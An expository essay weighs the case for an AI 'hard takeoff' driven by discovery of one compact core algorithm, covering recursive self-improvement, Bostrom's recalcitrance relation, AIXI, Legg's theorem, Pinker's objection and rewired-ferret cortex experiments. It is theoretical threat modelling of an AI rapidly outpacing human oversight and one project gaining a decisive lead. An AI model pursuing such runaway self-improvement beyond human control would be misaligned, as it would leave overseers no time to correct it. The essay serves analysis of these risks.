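# Hard takeoff and the claim that one algorithm suffices for general intelligence

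## Hard takeoff and the argument from a single algorithm

A hard takeoff, or "foom" in slang, is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability, or less, to far beyond it within hours to months. In a soft takeoff this takes years or decades, and people use many intermediate systems along the way. Much of the worry about a hard takeoff is that it would leave little time to react. Governments can pass laws and improve them over decades if they fall short, but in a takeoff lasting a few days they would have to rely on what they had prepared beforehand.

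Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to learn and do essentially any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in essentially every intellectual field. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), proposed that it must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. How long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence is a separate question from when AGI arrives, so someone can believe that AGI is a century away and that superintelligence would follow it within a week.

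*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the takeoff that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had in mind at anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. It contrasts this with industrialization, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and nobody could name the moment industrialization happened.

What an AI can do depends on its architecture (the general design by which a mind learns and thinks), its content (the specific knowledge and skills it holds) and its computing power (the number and speed of its processors). A newborn who grows up to be a physicist keeps much the same architecture but ends up with very different content. The line between architecture and content is blurry in many AI systems, but even a rough line lets us ask where the hard part of building AGI lies. People who argue for a hard takeoff from a single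 algorithm think nearly all the difficulty is in the architecture, and that the right architecture comes down to one compact method.

### Good's explosion and Yudkowsky's timescale

The idea that AI might outpace its makers dates back to at least 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He declined to guess what principles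 later machines would use.

Chalmers rebuilt the argument premise by premise and found that it depends mostly on what he called a proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more capable than the one before, fifty generations multiply the starting ability by about 117, which amounts to an explosion. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

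Even if the thesis holds, Good's argument doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Fifty generations would take half a century at one a year, but about seven weeks at one a day. Chalmers claimed only that each step beyond human-level AI would come within decades, which is compatible with a very soft takeoff. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes the "generation time", the time one cycle of improvement takes, central to the mathematics. Ability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero.

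In 1996, Yudkowsky made an argument for hard takeoff based on computing speed, which he later stopped endorsing. He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are AIs running on the computers. The first doubling then takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total.

The version of the claim usually called "foom" came twelve years later. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a blog exchange from late 2008 in which Yudkowsky, debating the economist Robin Hanson, predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". He meant that one AI would pull ahead of everything else within weeks or hours, rather than improving along with the economy over years or decades. It would then quickly produce technology that would take humans decades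 to develop.

Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff mainly because of feedback. A bond pays the same sum every year if its owner spends the interest, but the investment grows exponentially if the owner reinvests it. Humans have used their brains to advance science and technology for millennia without redesigning those brains, which is like spending the interest. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would be reinvesting it, a process called recursive self-improvement.

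Yudkowsky did not think that such a loop must explode. EURISKO, an early program that could modify its own rules of thumb, improved some of them, used the improved rules to make a few more changes, and then stalled. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall like this or to explode, because a pace that humans could comfortably follow would require diminishing returns of just the right strength. He also doubted that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving equations. The forecast of hours or weeks was a qualitative judgment, not a calculation.

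### A rate with two parts

A simple relation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom helps to show where speed could come from:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to improve the system by a given amount.

Suppose superintelligence is 1,000 points of ability above human level, and each point takes 50 researcher-months of work. A laboratory of 100 researchers would gain two points a month and take almost 42 years to get from human level to superintelligence, which would be a soft takeoff.

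The takeoff could become hard in two ways. The laboratory could use 10,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human, with the problem as difficult as before. It would gain 200 points a month and finish in five months. Or it could keep its 100 researchers and discover that a point now takes only half a researcher-month, with the same result. An observer who saw only the speed could not tell whether the research effort had grown or the problem had become easier. If both happened together, the climb would take about a day and a half.

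Good and Yudkowsky mostly described growth in the numerator, the effort applied to improving the system. Human engineers supply nearly all of that effort early on. Past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. If effort is proportional to ability, A, then A grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to A, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as A rises, for example in proportion to 1/A, then A grows at a rate proportional to A squared and becomes infinite at a finite date in the model. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes that infinity literally. Something outside the model would limit growth first, though the curve could still fit much of the rise before then.

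One objection is that "points of ability" do not exist. Bostrom conceded that the relation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. Chalmers avoided part of this difficulty by arguing that an explosion does not require a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some capacity can be used to increase itself and the capacities people care about increase with it. Programming ability is a candidate, since a system that programs well might write one that programs better, and skill at certain kinds of reasoning might improve too. How closely each such skill would track programming ability is an open question.

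The argument from a single algorithm concerns recalcitrance, the denominator. In one of Bostrom's examples of very low recalcitrance, programmers go a long time without finding one key insight. Meanwhile, everything else that AGI requires accumulates, and when they find the insight, the AI goes from well below human level to well above it without stopping in between. Such a stock of computing power or knowledge, already available and immediately usable when the missing ingredient is found, is called an overhang.

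### The argument in four premises

With its assumptions in the open, the argument has four premises.

1. A compact core algorithm for general intelligence exists: a short method of learning and reasoning that, given enough computing power and experience, would yield AGI.
2. Researchers have not found it yet, and partial versions of it achieve little.
3. Once someone finds it, the rest of the climb takes little further research, computing power or data.
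4. The finder gets far ahead before anyone else copies it.

If general intelligence depends on a single algorithm and near misses don't work, AI can remain weak even when fast computers are everywhere and centuries of human writing have been digitized. Once a team finds the algorithm, no long research program remains, so recalcitrance falls sharply. The team doesn't have to wait for hardware or data either, because both already exist. Bostrom imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed, and that masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Its architecture need not improve during those weeks, since the machine gains only content. Rivals would still lack the algorithm, so the takeoff would be local as well as hard.

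This would look like a break on a chart of AI progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such breaks by the years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a score has been rising by five points a year and one invention adds a hundred points, the invention is worth twenty years of progress. Anyone who accepts the four premises should expect a jump worth a very large number of years on the day of the discovery, with little warning from the earlier trend.

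The assumption that there is a compact core algorithm may be false. Hanson compared minds to cities, which work well mostly because people have got many details right. Nobody expects a theorist to discover the secret of cities and build one that outcompetes all the others. Hanson made the same point about tools, most of which need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users before they are any good. If minds are like that, no single discovery can make recalcitrance fall sharply, and a hard takeoff would have to come about some other way, such as through many small improvements made very quickly.

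Suppose instead that the algorithm exists but half of it gives half the benefit. Then people build products on the half they have, investors fund the next piece, and AI improves in steps. When the last piece arrives, the remaining jump is smaller, and the world has had years of practice with strong but incomplete systems. Much the same follows if researchers found the core algorithm some time ago, because whatever still separates AI from superintelligence would then have to be something else, such as scale, data or engineering.

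The assumption that little remains to be done after the algorithm is discovered combines several claims, any one of which could be false. The algorithm might need years of further research before it works reliably. It might need experience that no library contains and that a machine can gather only by acting in the world, at the speed of real events. Or it might need a great deal of hardware. Bostrom estimates that a project whose AI runs on a personal computer could expand it by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while expanding one that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more, and new chip factories normally take years to build. If the algorithm needs that much hardware, the speed of the takeoff will depend on how fast more can be built.

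In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that hardware would not be the obstacle, and suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of that day, or perhaps even on one from 1996. He offered this as a rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. The retrospective essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* explains why the guess matters for speed. An AI in a basement that lacks only algorithms could discover them overnight, whereas one that lacks computing power has to rent, buy or steal it, which takes longer and is easier for others to notice.

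If rivals copy the method within days, many projects take off together. Their progress may be just as fast, so this is still a hard takeoff, but it is no longer local, because no single team ends up far ahead. Hanson listed information leaks and shared standards among the things that keep competitors close together. Yudkowsky thought improvements would stay within the project that made them, because AI projects built on incompatible designs could not easily use each other's code, as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts.

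A method compact enough for one team to finish is also compact enough for one employee to take to a rival, which could threaten the team's lead. A hard takeoff can still protect that lead. If the rise in capability takes a week after the discovery, a rival who gets the algorithm after a month is too late. Ord notes that rapid self-improvement widens the gap in capability between a leader and a competitor a few months behind.

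Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain and running its detailed structure as software that behaves as the brain did. This would produce general intelligence without anyone knowing the core algorithm. The discovery that the argument depends on could then come after machines as capable as people were already at work, some of them perhaps looking for the algorithm.

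## What "one algorithm" can mean

People who say that general intelligence rests on one algorithm may be making any of four claims:

- A short program for general intelligence exists (the short-program claim).
- One learning rule runs throughout the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer (the cortex claim).
- One design insight that nobody has had yet separates present AI from AGI (the missing-insight claim).
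- One training recipe that researchers already know would produce AGI if they scaled it up far enough (the known-recipe claim).

The argument for a hard takeoff depends on the short-program claim and something close to the missing-insight claim. The known-recipe claim doesn't support the argument, because it contradicts the premise that researchers have yet to find the algorithm. The cortex claim supports it only indirectly, as evidence that a compact method can work.

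Each of the four claims could be true while the other three are false. Suppose a thousand-line program would outthink everyone if it ran on an impossibly large computer. The cortex might still use a dozen learning rules, and engineers might need to combine hundreds of inventions to reach AGI, in which case neither a single insight nor a bigger training run would be enough. Or suppose the cortex does use one learning rule, but the rule is useless without a lot of specialised machinery that evolution built elsewhere in the brain. Then the full design is long, and engineers who copy the rule still have most of the work to do.

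The claim that only one insight is missing could be true of a large, complicated system. An AI with a hundred elaborate parts might lack only a good way to keep learning after training. Adding that part would produce AGI, but the whole algorithm would still be long. A known recipe could also suffice without being compact, if it consisted of many training stages and thousands of hand-made exercises.

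In these cases, the short-program claim is about programs that are practical to run. The claim is much harder to deny if running time is unlimited.

The claim also comes in stronger and weaker forms. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, favours the idea that simple principles explain intelligence, much as Newton's theory of gravity explained the motions of planets, comets and tides. But it doubts that anyone will ever implement AI in a thousand lines of code or fewer. It also recounts a 1980s debate in which the mathematician Jack Schwartz said that some of the progress AI enthusiasts were promising might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Even if each principle is simple, finding them all could take many discoveries.

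### Solomonoff's predictor

The short-program claim has a precise mathematical form, which began with a method that AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 for predicting the next item in a sequence. The method takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far and combines their predictions, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Each extra bit therefore halves a program's weight.

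Suppose the data are 01010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints "01" forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints "01" four times, then only 1s. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−20, a ratio of 1,024 to 1, so the method gives a 99.9% probability that the next bit is 0.

In general, the weight of a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

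*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes M(x) as the probability that a universal computer (one that can run any program) prints something beginning with x when coin flips supply its program. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. Simple explanations get most of the weight, but complicated ones keep some until the data contradict them. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out that the shortest programs contribute most of this probability, so M(x) is roughly 2^−K(x), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x.

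The method learns quickly. Suppose the shortest program for some endless sequence is 1,000 bits long. That program starts with a weight of 2^−1,000 and never loses it, because it never gets a bit wrong. Whenever the method predicts the wrong bit, at least half of the total weight was on programs that didn't predict the right one, and all of those drop out. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^−1,000, so it can halve at most 1,000 times, and the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes. Solomonoff proved a related result, that the method's probabilities converge on the true ones for sequences with randomness in them, provided that some program can compute those true probabilities.

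### AIXI, term by term

A predictor only watches. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to an agent that acts, and named it AIXI. In each cycle k, AIXI takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. This continues until a final cycle, m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing an action in one line. In the version below, the brackets after each "max" and "Σ" hold whatever it ranges over:

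aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- q is a candidate world, a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. U is the universal computer that runs it. The condition on q admits only programs that return exactly the observations and rewards in question. Some of these have already happened, so any program that contradicts AIXI's past experience is out.
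- 2^−ℓ(q) is Solomonoff's weight, which favours simple worlds over complicated ones.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from the present cycle to the last.
- Each Σ(or) averages over what the world might send back, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent acts, sees the result and acts again, much as a chess player works through moves and replies.
- arg max(aₖ) selects the action that comes out best for the present cycle. AIXI takes it, sees what happens and does the whole calculation again.

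Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit AIXI's experience. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right, and a 12-bit program does the reverse. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right, and AIXI pulls the left. If the 12-bit program gave a reward of 5 for the right lever, that lever's expected reward would be 1.0, and AIXI would pull it instead.

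The formula contains nothing specific to language, vision or physics. Hutter expects abilities in these areas to emerge because they help to collect reward, though he acknowledges that most such claims still lack proofs. He compares this to fractals, where a rule as short as z → z² + c generates endless detail.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence. It measures intelligence by an agent's average performance over every computable task, giving simple tasks more weight, and AIXI by definition has the highest possible score. Because AIXI is a method of learning, the report compares it with the architecture and training algorithm of a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text, and not with a finished model already trained on a large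 part of the internet. The report adds that a more specialised learner may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI is bound to win eventually as the set broadens.

### What the short formula costs

No computer can run AIXI, however powerful it is. To find every program that fits the data, AIXI would have to determine what each program eventually prints. A program that has printed nothing so far might print the right thing after a billion years, or it might run forever and print nothing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which will happen.

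A program can approach some uncomputable quantities, giving better answers the longer it runs. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI's choices cannot be approached even in this way. One reason is that when two actions have exactly the same value, a program may never be able to establish that they are tied. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. Leike and Hutter showed that a program can approach such an agent, given a suitable definition of long-run reward, but there is no way to know when the program has run for long enough.

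Hutter's own remedy was AIXItl. Its code is tiny, and it considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Before the first cycle, AIXItl searches all proofs up to some fixed length to find programs that provably never overestimate their reward. In each cycle it runs every program that passed and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

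AIXItl may have to run each of the 2^l strings of l bits as a program for t steps, so choosing one action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, about the length of a text message, that would be around 10^301 steps even if each program ran for only one step. A computer that had executed a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36.

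A program that does anything very intelligent probably needs more than 125 characters. A thousand lines of code, at 30 characters a line, come to 240,000 bits, and 2^240,000 has about 72,000 digits. These figures exclude the initial search for proofs, which Hutter expects to take much longer than all the actions together, because proofs are typically much longer than the programs.

Weaker approximations do run. Hutter describes one that learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without anyone giving it the rules. This is an achievement for a single general method, but it is still far from AGI.

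Being short to state, being easy to find and needing little computation are three different properties of an algorithm. AIXI is short to state, and one researcher found it, but nobody can run it. Hutter gives another example from cryptography. To read an RSA-encrypted message without the secret key, you only need to find the two large prime numbers whose product is the public key. A program that tries every possible divisor is only a few lines long, but for keys of the usual size it would run for far longer than the age of the universe. AIXI would need very little data to learn the decryption rule, because the rule is short, but that doesn't make the rule any faster to apply. Faster programs are often longer. Hutter's example is the digits of π, which some short programs compute slowly and some longer ones compute fast.

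A program can also be short and need little computation to run, but be very hard to find. There are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits, so even if one of them did something wonderful, trying them in turn would in practice never reach it. AIXI is evidence that the algorithm a hard takeoff depends on could be short, but not that it would run on existing hardware.

Hutter rejects the view that intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas, but agrees that a practical system should start with many special-purpose methods to reduce the computing load. He thinks a more serious problem is that evolution performed an enormous amount of computation and may have stored some of the results in human genes. If so, even a cleverly designed short program might take far too long to rediscover that information.

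### Legg's theorem

No predictor that a computer can run is nearly as short and general as Solomonoff's. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved this in his 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

Legg allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and counted it as having learned a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes. Even under these generous assumptions, any computable predictor p that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity, K(p), of at least about n. More precisely, K(p) > n − c, where c is a fixed constant.

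The proof starts by building a sequence that defeats a given predictor. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing all the earlier bits, so the predictor is wrong every time. The program that generates this sequence is the predictor plus a short instruction to flip its answers. If the predictor is 10,000 bits long and the extra instruction takes 100, the predictor fails on a sequence of complexity at most 10,100. A predictor that never fails on sequences of complexity up to a million bits must therefore be at least about a million bits long.

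Legg also showed that predictors only slightly more complex than n can learn all of these sequences, so the lower limit is nearly exact. But in any given system of axioms, above some level of complexity that Legg puts at around 1,000, no proof can establish that a particular predictor can do this.

The theorem rules out a short computable predictor that learns every sequence, or even every sequence up to a fairly high complexity. It does not rule out a short program for AGI, because the sequences that only complex predictors can learn are all practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that one short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2^n steps to produce, for all large enough n. At n = 100 the limit is about 10^30 steps, and it doubles with each further bit. Any process that produces data at a reasonable rate stays within this limit, and people can't learn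 the sequences beyond it either.

That short predictor is too slow to be practical, though. To predict bit n+1, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. The proof also works for measures of complexity that take running time into account, because flipping a prediction takes almost no computation. So any predictor that is practical to run will fail on some sequence that is practical to generate. That sequence may be very contrived, like the output of an opponent who has a copy of the predictor and always does the opposite of what it predicts.

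A simple system can't get around the theorem by learning from the sequence itself. Legg's predictor takes the sequence's entire past as input at every step, so the theorem already covers anything it could work out from that past. Practice in isolation doesn't help either, because it adds little complexity. A program that learns chess by playing against itself may end up with billions of finely tuned numbers, but anyone with the original code and the random numbers it used could regenerate them all. By Kolmogorov's measure, the finished player is therefore hardly more complex than that code and those random numbers.

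A compact training program that processes trillions of words of human writing produces a model containing a great deal of information that was not in the code. The trained model can be a complex predictor in Legg's sense, so it may learn sequences that the code alone could not. Legg's theorem is therefore compatible with a compact architecture, as long as the system gets enough of its content from outside.

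### Pinker's objection and no free lunch

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that general intelligence exists for a core algorithm to produce. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Pinker's case with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defines intelligence roughly as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is smart for a team trying to win under professional rules would be stupid if the team were trying to lose, and may be foolish under college rules. Pinker argues that no physical system can know everything about the laws of its world, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects no "wonder algorithm", "just better and better gadgets". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's line "The trick is that there is no trick" summed up a similar view of the mind.

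Psychologists measure something they call general intelligence, or g. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Pinker accepts that g is a useful statistic, but compares it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but that correlation doesn't explain how bodies work or mean that swimming and fencing use the same mechanism.

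Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would consist of. Hutter had done this more than twenty years earlier with AIXI. AIXI also deals with the point about goals, because the reward is an input. An agent using the formula would try to win or lose a game depending on which outcome was rewarded. However, Pinker wants an account of intelligence as a mechanism, and a formula that nobody can compute doesn't provide one.

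Aaronson replied by imagining an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker answered that Einstein's judgment was poor in other fields, such as world affairs, and that a thousandfold speedup hardly matters when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Aaronson pointed out that the imagined AI would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts among theories as well as the extra speed.

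That is a good reason to think superintelligence is possible, but not a reason to believe in a core algorithm. Aaronson's AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. If that brain were made up of a thousand unrelated mechanisms, the simulation would run all of them, and the AI would be just as impressive.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson addressed the question of a single mechanism more directly with another comparison. A sceptic in the nineteenth century could have asked why anyone would expect one device to play music, keep a calendar, send messages to friends and do difficult calculations. One device now does all of these things, so a wide variety of tasks doesn't prove that each needs its own machine. Still, each task needed its own software, and Pinker could say that intelligence corresponds to the software in this comparison.

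A commenter on Aaronson's post backed Pinker with the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which all learning algorithms do equally well on average over all possible environments, weighted equally. For example, consider all 1,024 strings of ten bits. Among the strings that share the same first few bits, half continue with a 0 and half with a 1. Any rule for predicting each bit from the ones before it will therefore average five right out of ten, no better than guessing 0 every time.

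Aaronson replied that hardly anyone cares how an algorithm performs in a uniformly random environment. In such an environment the past doesn't help predict the future, and human brains would be useless too. The physical, biological and social worlds have a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For a formal version, Aaronson suggested replacing equal weights with Solomonoff's, which favour simple environments. A string of a thousand 0s then gets vastly more weight than a typical random string of the same length, and an algorithm that looks for patterns does much better than one that doesn't.

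This answers the theorem, but no agent does best in every structured world either. Hutter gives an example of two very simple worlds. In one, an agent gets a reward in every later cycle if its first action is 1, and never gets any if its first action is 0. In the other, the results are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in risks losing all later reward whichever action it chooses.

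The existence of structure also leaves open how many different learners are needed to exploit it with practical resources. Vision, language and mathematics might each have patterns that only a specialized method can learn within those limits. In that case Pinker would be right about every practical machine, and AIXI would not be a counterexample. Only experience can settle how wide a range of tasks one practical learner can cover.

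Experience since 2022 counts against the idea that each goal needs its own gadget. Pinker's essay remarked that no one was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. General-purpose models did this work, though it doesn't follow that they contain a single compact algorithm. Human brains are also more versatile than their evolutionary history would suggest. Aaronson observes that some people are very good at algebraic number theory, even though it had no survival value for our ancestors and evolution did not optimise the brain for it.

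## What the brain shows about a single learning algorithm

The human brain is a working general intelligence, so both sides of the argument look to it for evidence. Perception, language and planning all depend heavily on the cortex, which has more than 10 billion neurons (nerve cells). If a single learning rule runs throughout the cortex, then one compact method can produce a wide range of abilities on hardware that fits inside a skull. AIXI can't show this, because no computer can run it. If the cortex instead consists of many different mechanisms, believers in a core algorithm lose their best natural example.

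### Mountcastle's proposal

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of one small module, repeated many times. The module, called a column, is a narrow cylinder of neurons that runs from the surface of the cortex to its base. *The life of the cortical column* recounts how he generalised from experiments on cats and monkeys to the idea that every column turns inputs into outputs in the same way. He wrote that there was "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". On this view, one area handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes, and another controls movement because its outputs lead to the muscles.

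Part of the evidence was that anatomists found about 110 neurons in cylinders of cortex 30 micrometres wide almost everywhere they counted. Studies of embryos also seemed to fit, because new neurons climb along supporting cells arranged like spokes and end up stacked in vertical bands.

The inventor Jeff Hawkins popularized the idea in the 2004 book *On Intelligence*. In a passage quoted in *How uniform is the neocortex?*, Hawkins says Mountcastle concluded that all regions of the cortex perform "a common algorithm". Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle claimed only a similar "processing" function. The difference matters because two areas could have the same wiring plan and process signals in similar ways, yet differ in how experience changes their connections. A core algorithm for learning requires experience to change connections in the same way in both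 areas.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, taught students a more cautious version of the claim, the "one learning algorithm hypothesis", that much of intelligence might come from one or a few learning algorithms. He didn't claim to know whether the brain works this way, and he thought nobody knew what the algorithm would be.

### The rewired ferrets

Hawkins, Ng and many others relied on a series of experiments with ferrets, which are born so early in brain development that surgeons can still redirect the fibres growing from their eyes. Normally, signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain with separate parts for vision and hearing. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT cut off the hearing part of the thalamus from its usual inputs and destroyed a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eyes would have ended. Some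 of those fibres then grew into the hearing part, which relayed their signals to the auditory cortex through its normal connections.

In the visual cortex of an ordinary ferret, many neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle, and some respond best to movement in a particular direction. Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, recorded from single neurons in the rewired auditory cortex and found the same kinds of selectivity, to about the same degree. But these neurons responded more weakly than those in the visual cortex, and each responded to a larger part of the scene.

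In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) examined how neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were arranged. They imaged the exposed cortex of four rewired ferrets and three normal ones while the animals viewed moving stripes. In the primary visual cortex (V1), neurons that respond most strongly to stripes at similar angles sit together in patches, and the patches meet at points like the vanes of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex formed the same type of map, but cruder, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in V1.

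The wiring inside the cortex had changed too. Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one spot and found about 12 patches of connected cells in both V1 and the rewired cortex, but only about 4 in normal auditory cortex. The patches in the rewired cortex were larger and less regularly spaced than those in V1. The surgeons had not touched these connections, so the new pattern of activity must have shaped them.

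None of this shows that the ferrets could see with their auditory cortex, so Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested it by rewiring only one half of each ferret's brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the test. The experimenters trained the ferrets to go left when they saw a light with the normal half of the brain and right when they heard a sound. Then they flashed a light that only the rewired half would receive. If the ferrets had experienced this light as a sound, they should have gone right, but they went left.

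Further surgery confirmed that the rewired auditory cortex was responsible for the response to the light. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that destroying the visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side made no significant difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex abolished the response to the light but not the response to sounds.

The rewired ferrets' vision was poor, though. They could tell wide stripes from narrower ones, but not when the stripes were as fine as the normal visual pathway can distinguish. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* points out that the tests covered only very gross aspects of vision. Sur told MIT News, in *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, that the environment does not "write on a blank slate". Georgia State University reports that later work in Pallas's laboratory found that the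 rewiring damaged what remained of the auditory cortex's hearing function.

### What the ferrets leave open

Makin and Krakauer argue that no part of the cortex takes on a truly new function, even early in life. They accept that the rewired auditory cortex was responsible for the ferrets' responses to light, but they think it was detecting a signal, a generic job it could already do. Auditory and visual cortex have similar basic circuits. In both, signals from the thalamus arrive in a middle layer, local loops amplify them, and inhibitory neurons limit the activity.

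This objection may not weaken Mountcastle's claim much. If the two areas perform the same operation on whatever reaches them, the auditory cortex didn't need a new function, which is roughly what Mountcastle would have predicted. It is a stronger objection to extending the result to the rest of the cortex. The ferret experiment doesn't show whether the rewiring would have worked if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, a question Makin and Krakauer raise. That area is involved in planning and doesn't share the features of a primary sensory area.

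*Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) reports that 15% to 20% of neurons in the primary auditory areas of normal ferrets are sensitive to visual input. Sharma and colleagues found no visual activity in the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets, but their imaging measured the combined activity of many neurons and might have missed a scattered minority. Rewiring may therefore have strengthened some existing visual connections as well as creating new ones. That would make the rewired ferrets' behaviour less surprising, but it wouldn't by itself explain the pinwheel map.

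The same results could also arise without any general learning rule. *How uniform is the neocortex?* compares areas of cortex to stem cells, which start out alike and then follow different genetic programs depending on their surroundings. Perhaps every patch of cortex carries one program for vision and another for hearing, and the type of incoming signal selects between them. In that case, the ferrets' auditory cortex would have switched on a ready-made visual program.

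Skills that evolution could not have prepared for are a better test of this alternative. Blind people can learn to use a device that turns a camera image into a pattern on the tongue, and some learn to find their way using the echoes of their own clicks. Reading Braille activates the visual cortex of many blind people. No genetic program for Braille can exist, so general learning must be at least partly responsible. Makin and Krakauer reply that the effects are mostly in higher visual areas, which may handle touch and sound in sighted people too. If so, people's ability to learn Braille doesn't show that every patch of cortex could have learned it.

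Brain damage is similarly hard to interpret. One man lost the left half of his brain at age five, yet had above-average intelligence as an adult, graduated from college and held a steady job. *How uniform is the neocortex?* concludes that the right half must have taken over the left half's functions. But in most people language already activates both halves, though the left more strongly. Makin and Krakauer describe a person born without a left temporal lobe whose language activity was in the matching areas on the right, where other people also show some. They add that most babies who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities, which you wouldn't expect if any healthy patch of cortex could easily learn any job. But those strokes often destroy connecting fibres too, which can keep even a perfectly general learner from receiving the signals it needs to learn.

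### How much design fits in a genome

A different argument for a compact design starts with DNA. Michael Nielsen, who wrote *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, estimated how much genetic information separates human brains from chimpanzee brains. The two genomes differ at about 125 million of their roughly 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair has four possible values and so takes two bits to specify, which makes the difference 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of it concerns the brain. Nielsen assumed half, or 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million words of English, or 30 copies of the King James Bible.

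Nielsen estimated that describing the brain's wiring takes about 7 × 10^16 bits, allowing ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections. That is about 560 million times the genetic figure, so the genes can't contain a list of connections. They have to specify general principles and leave the details to growth and learning.

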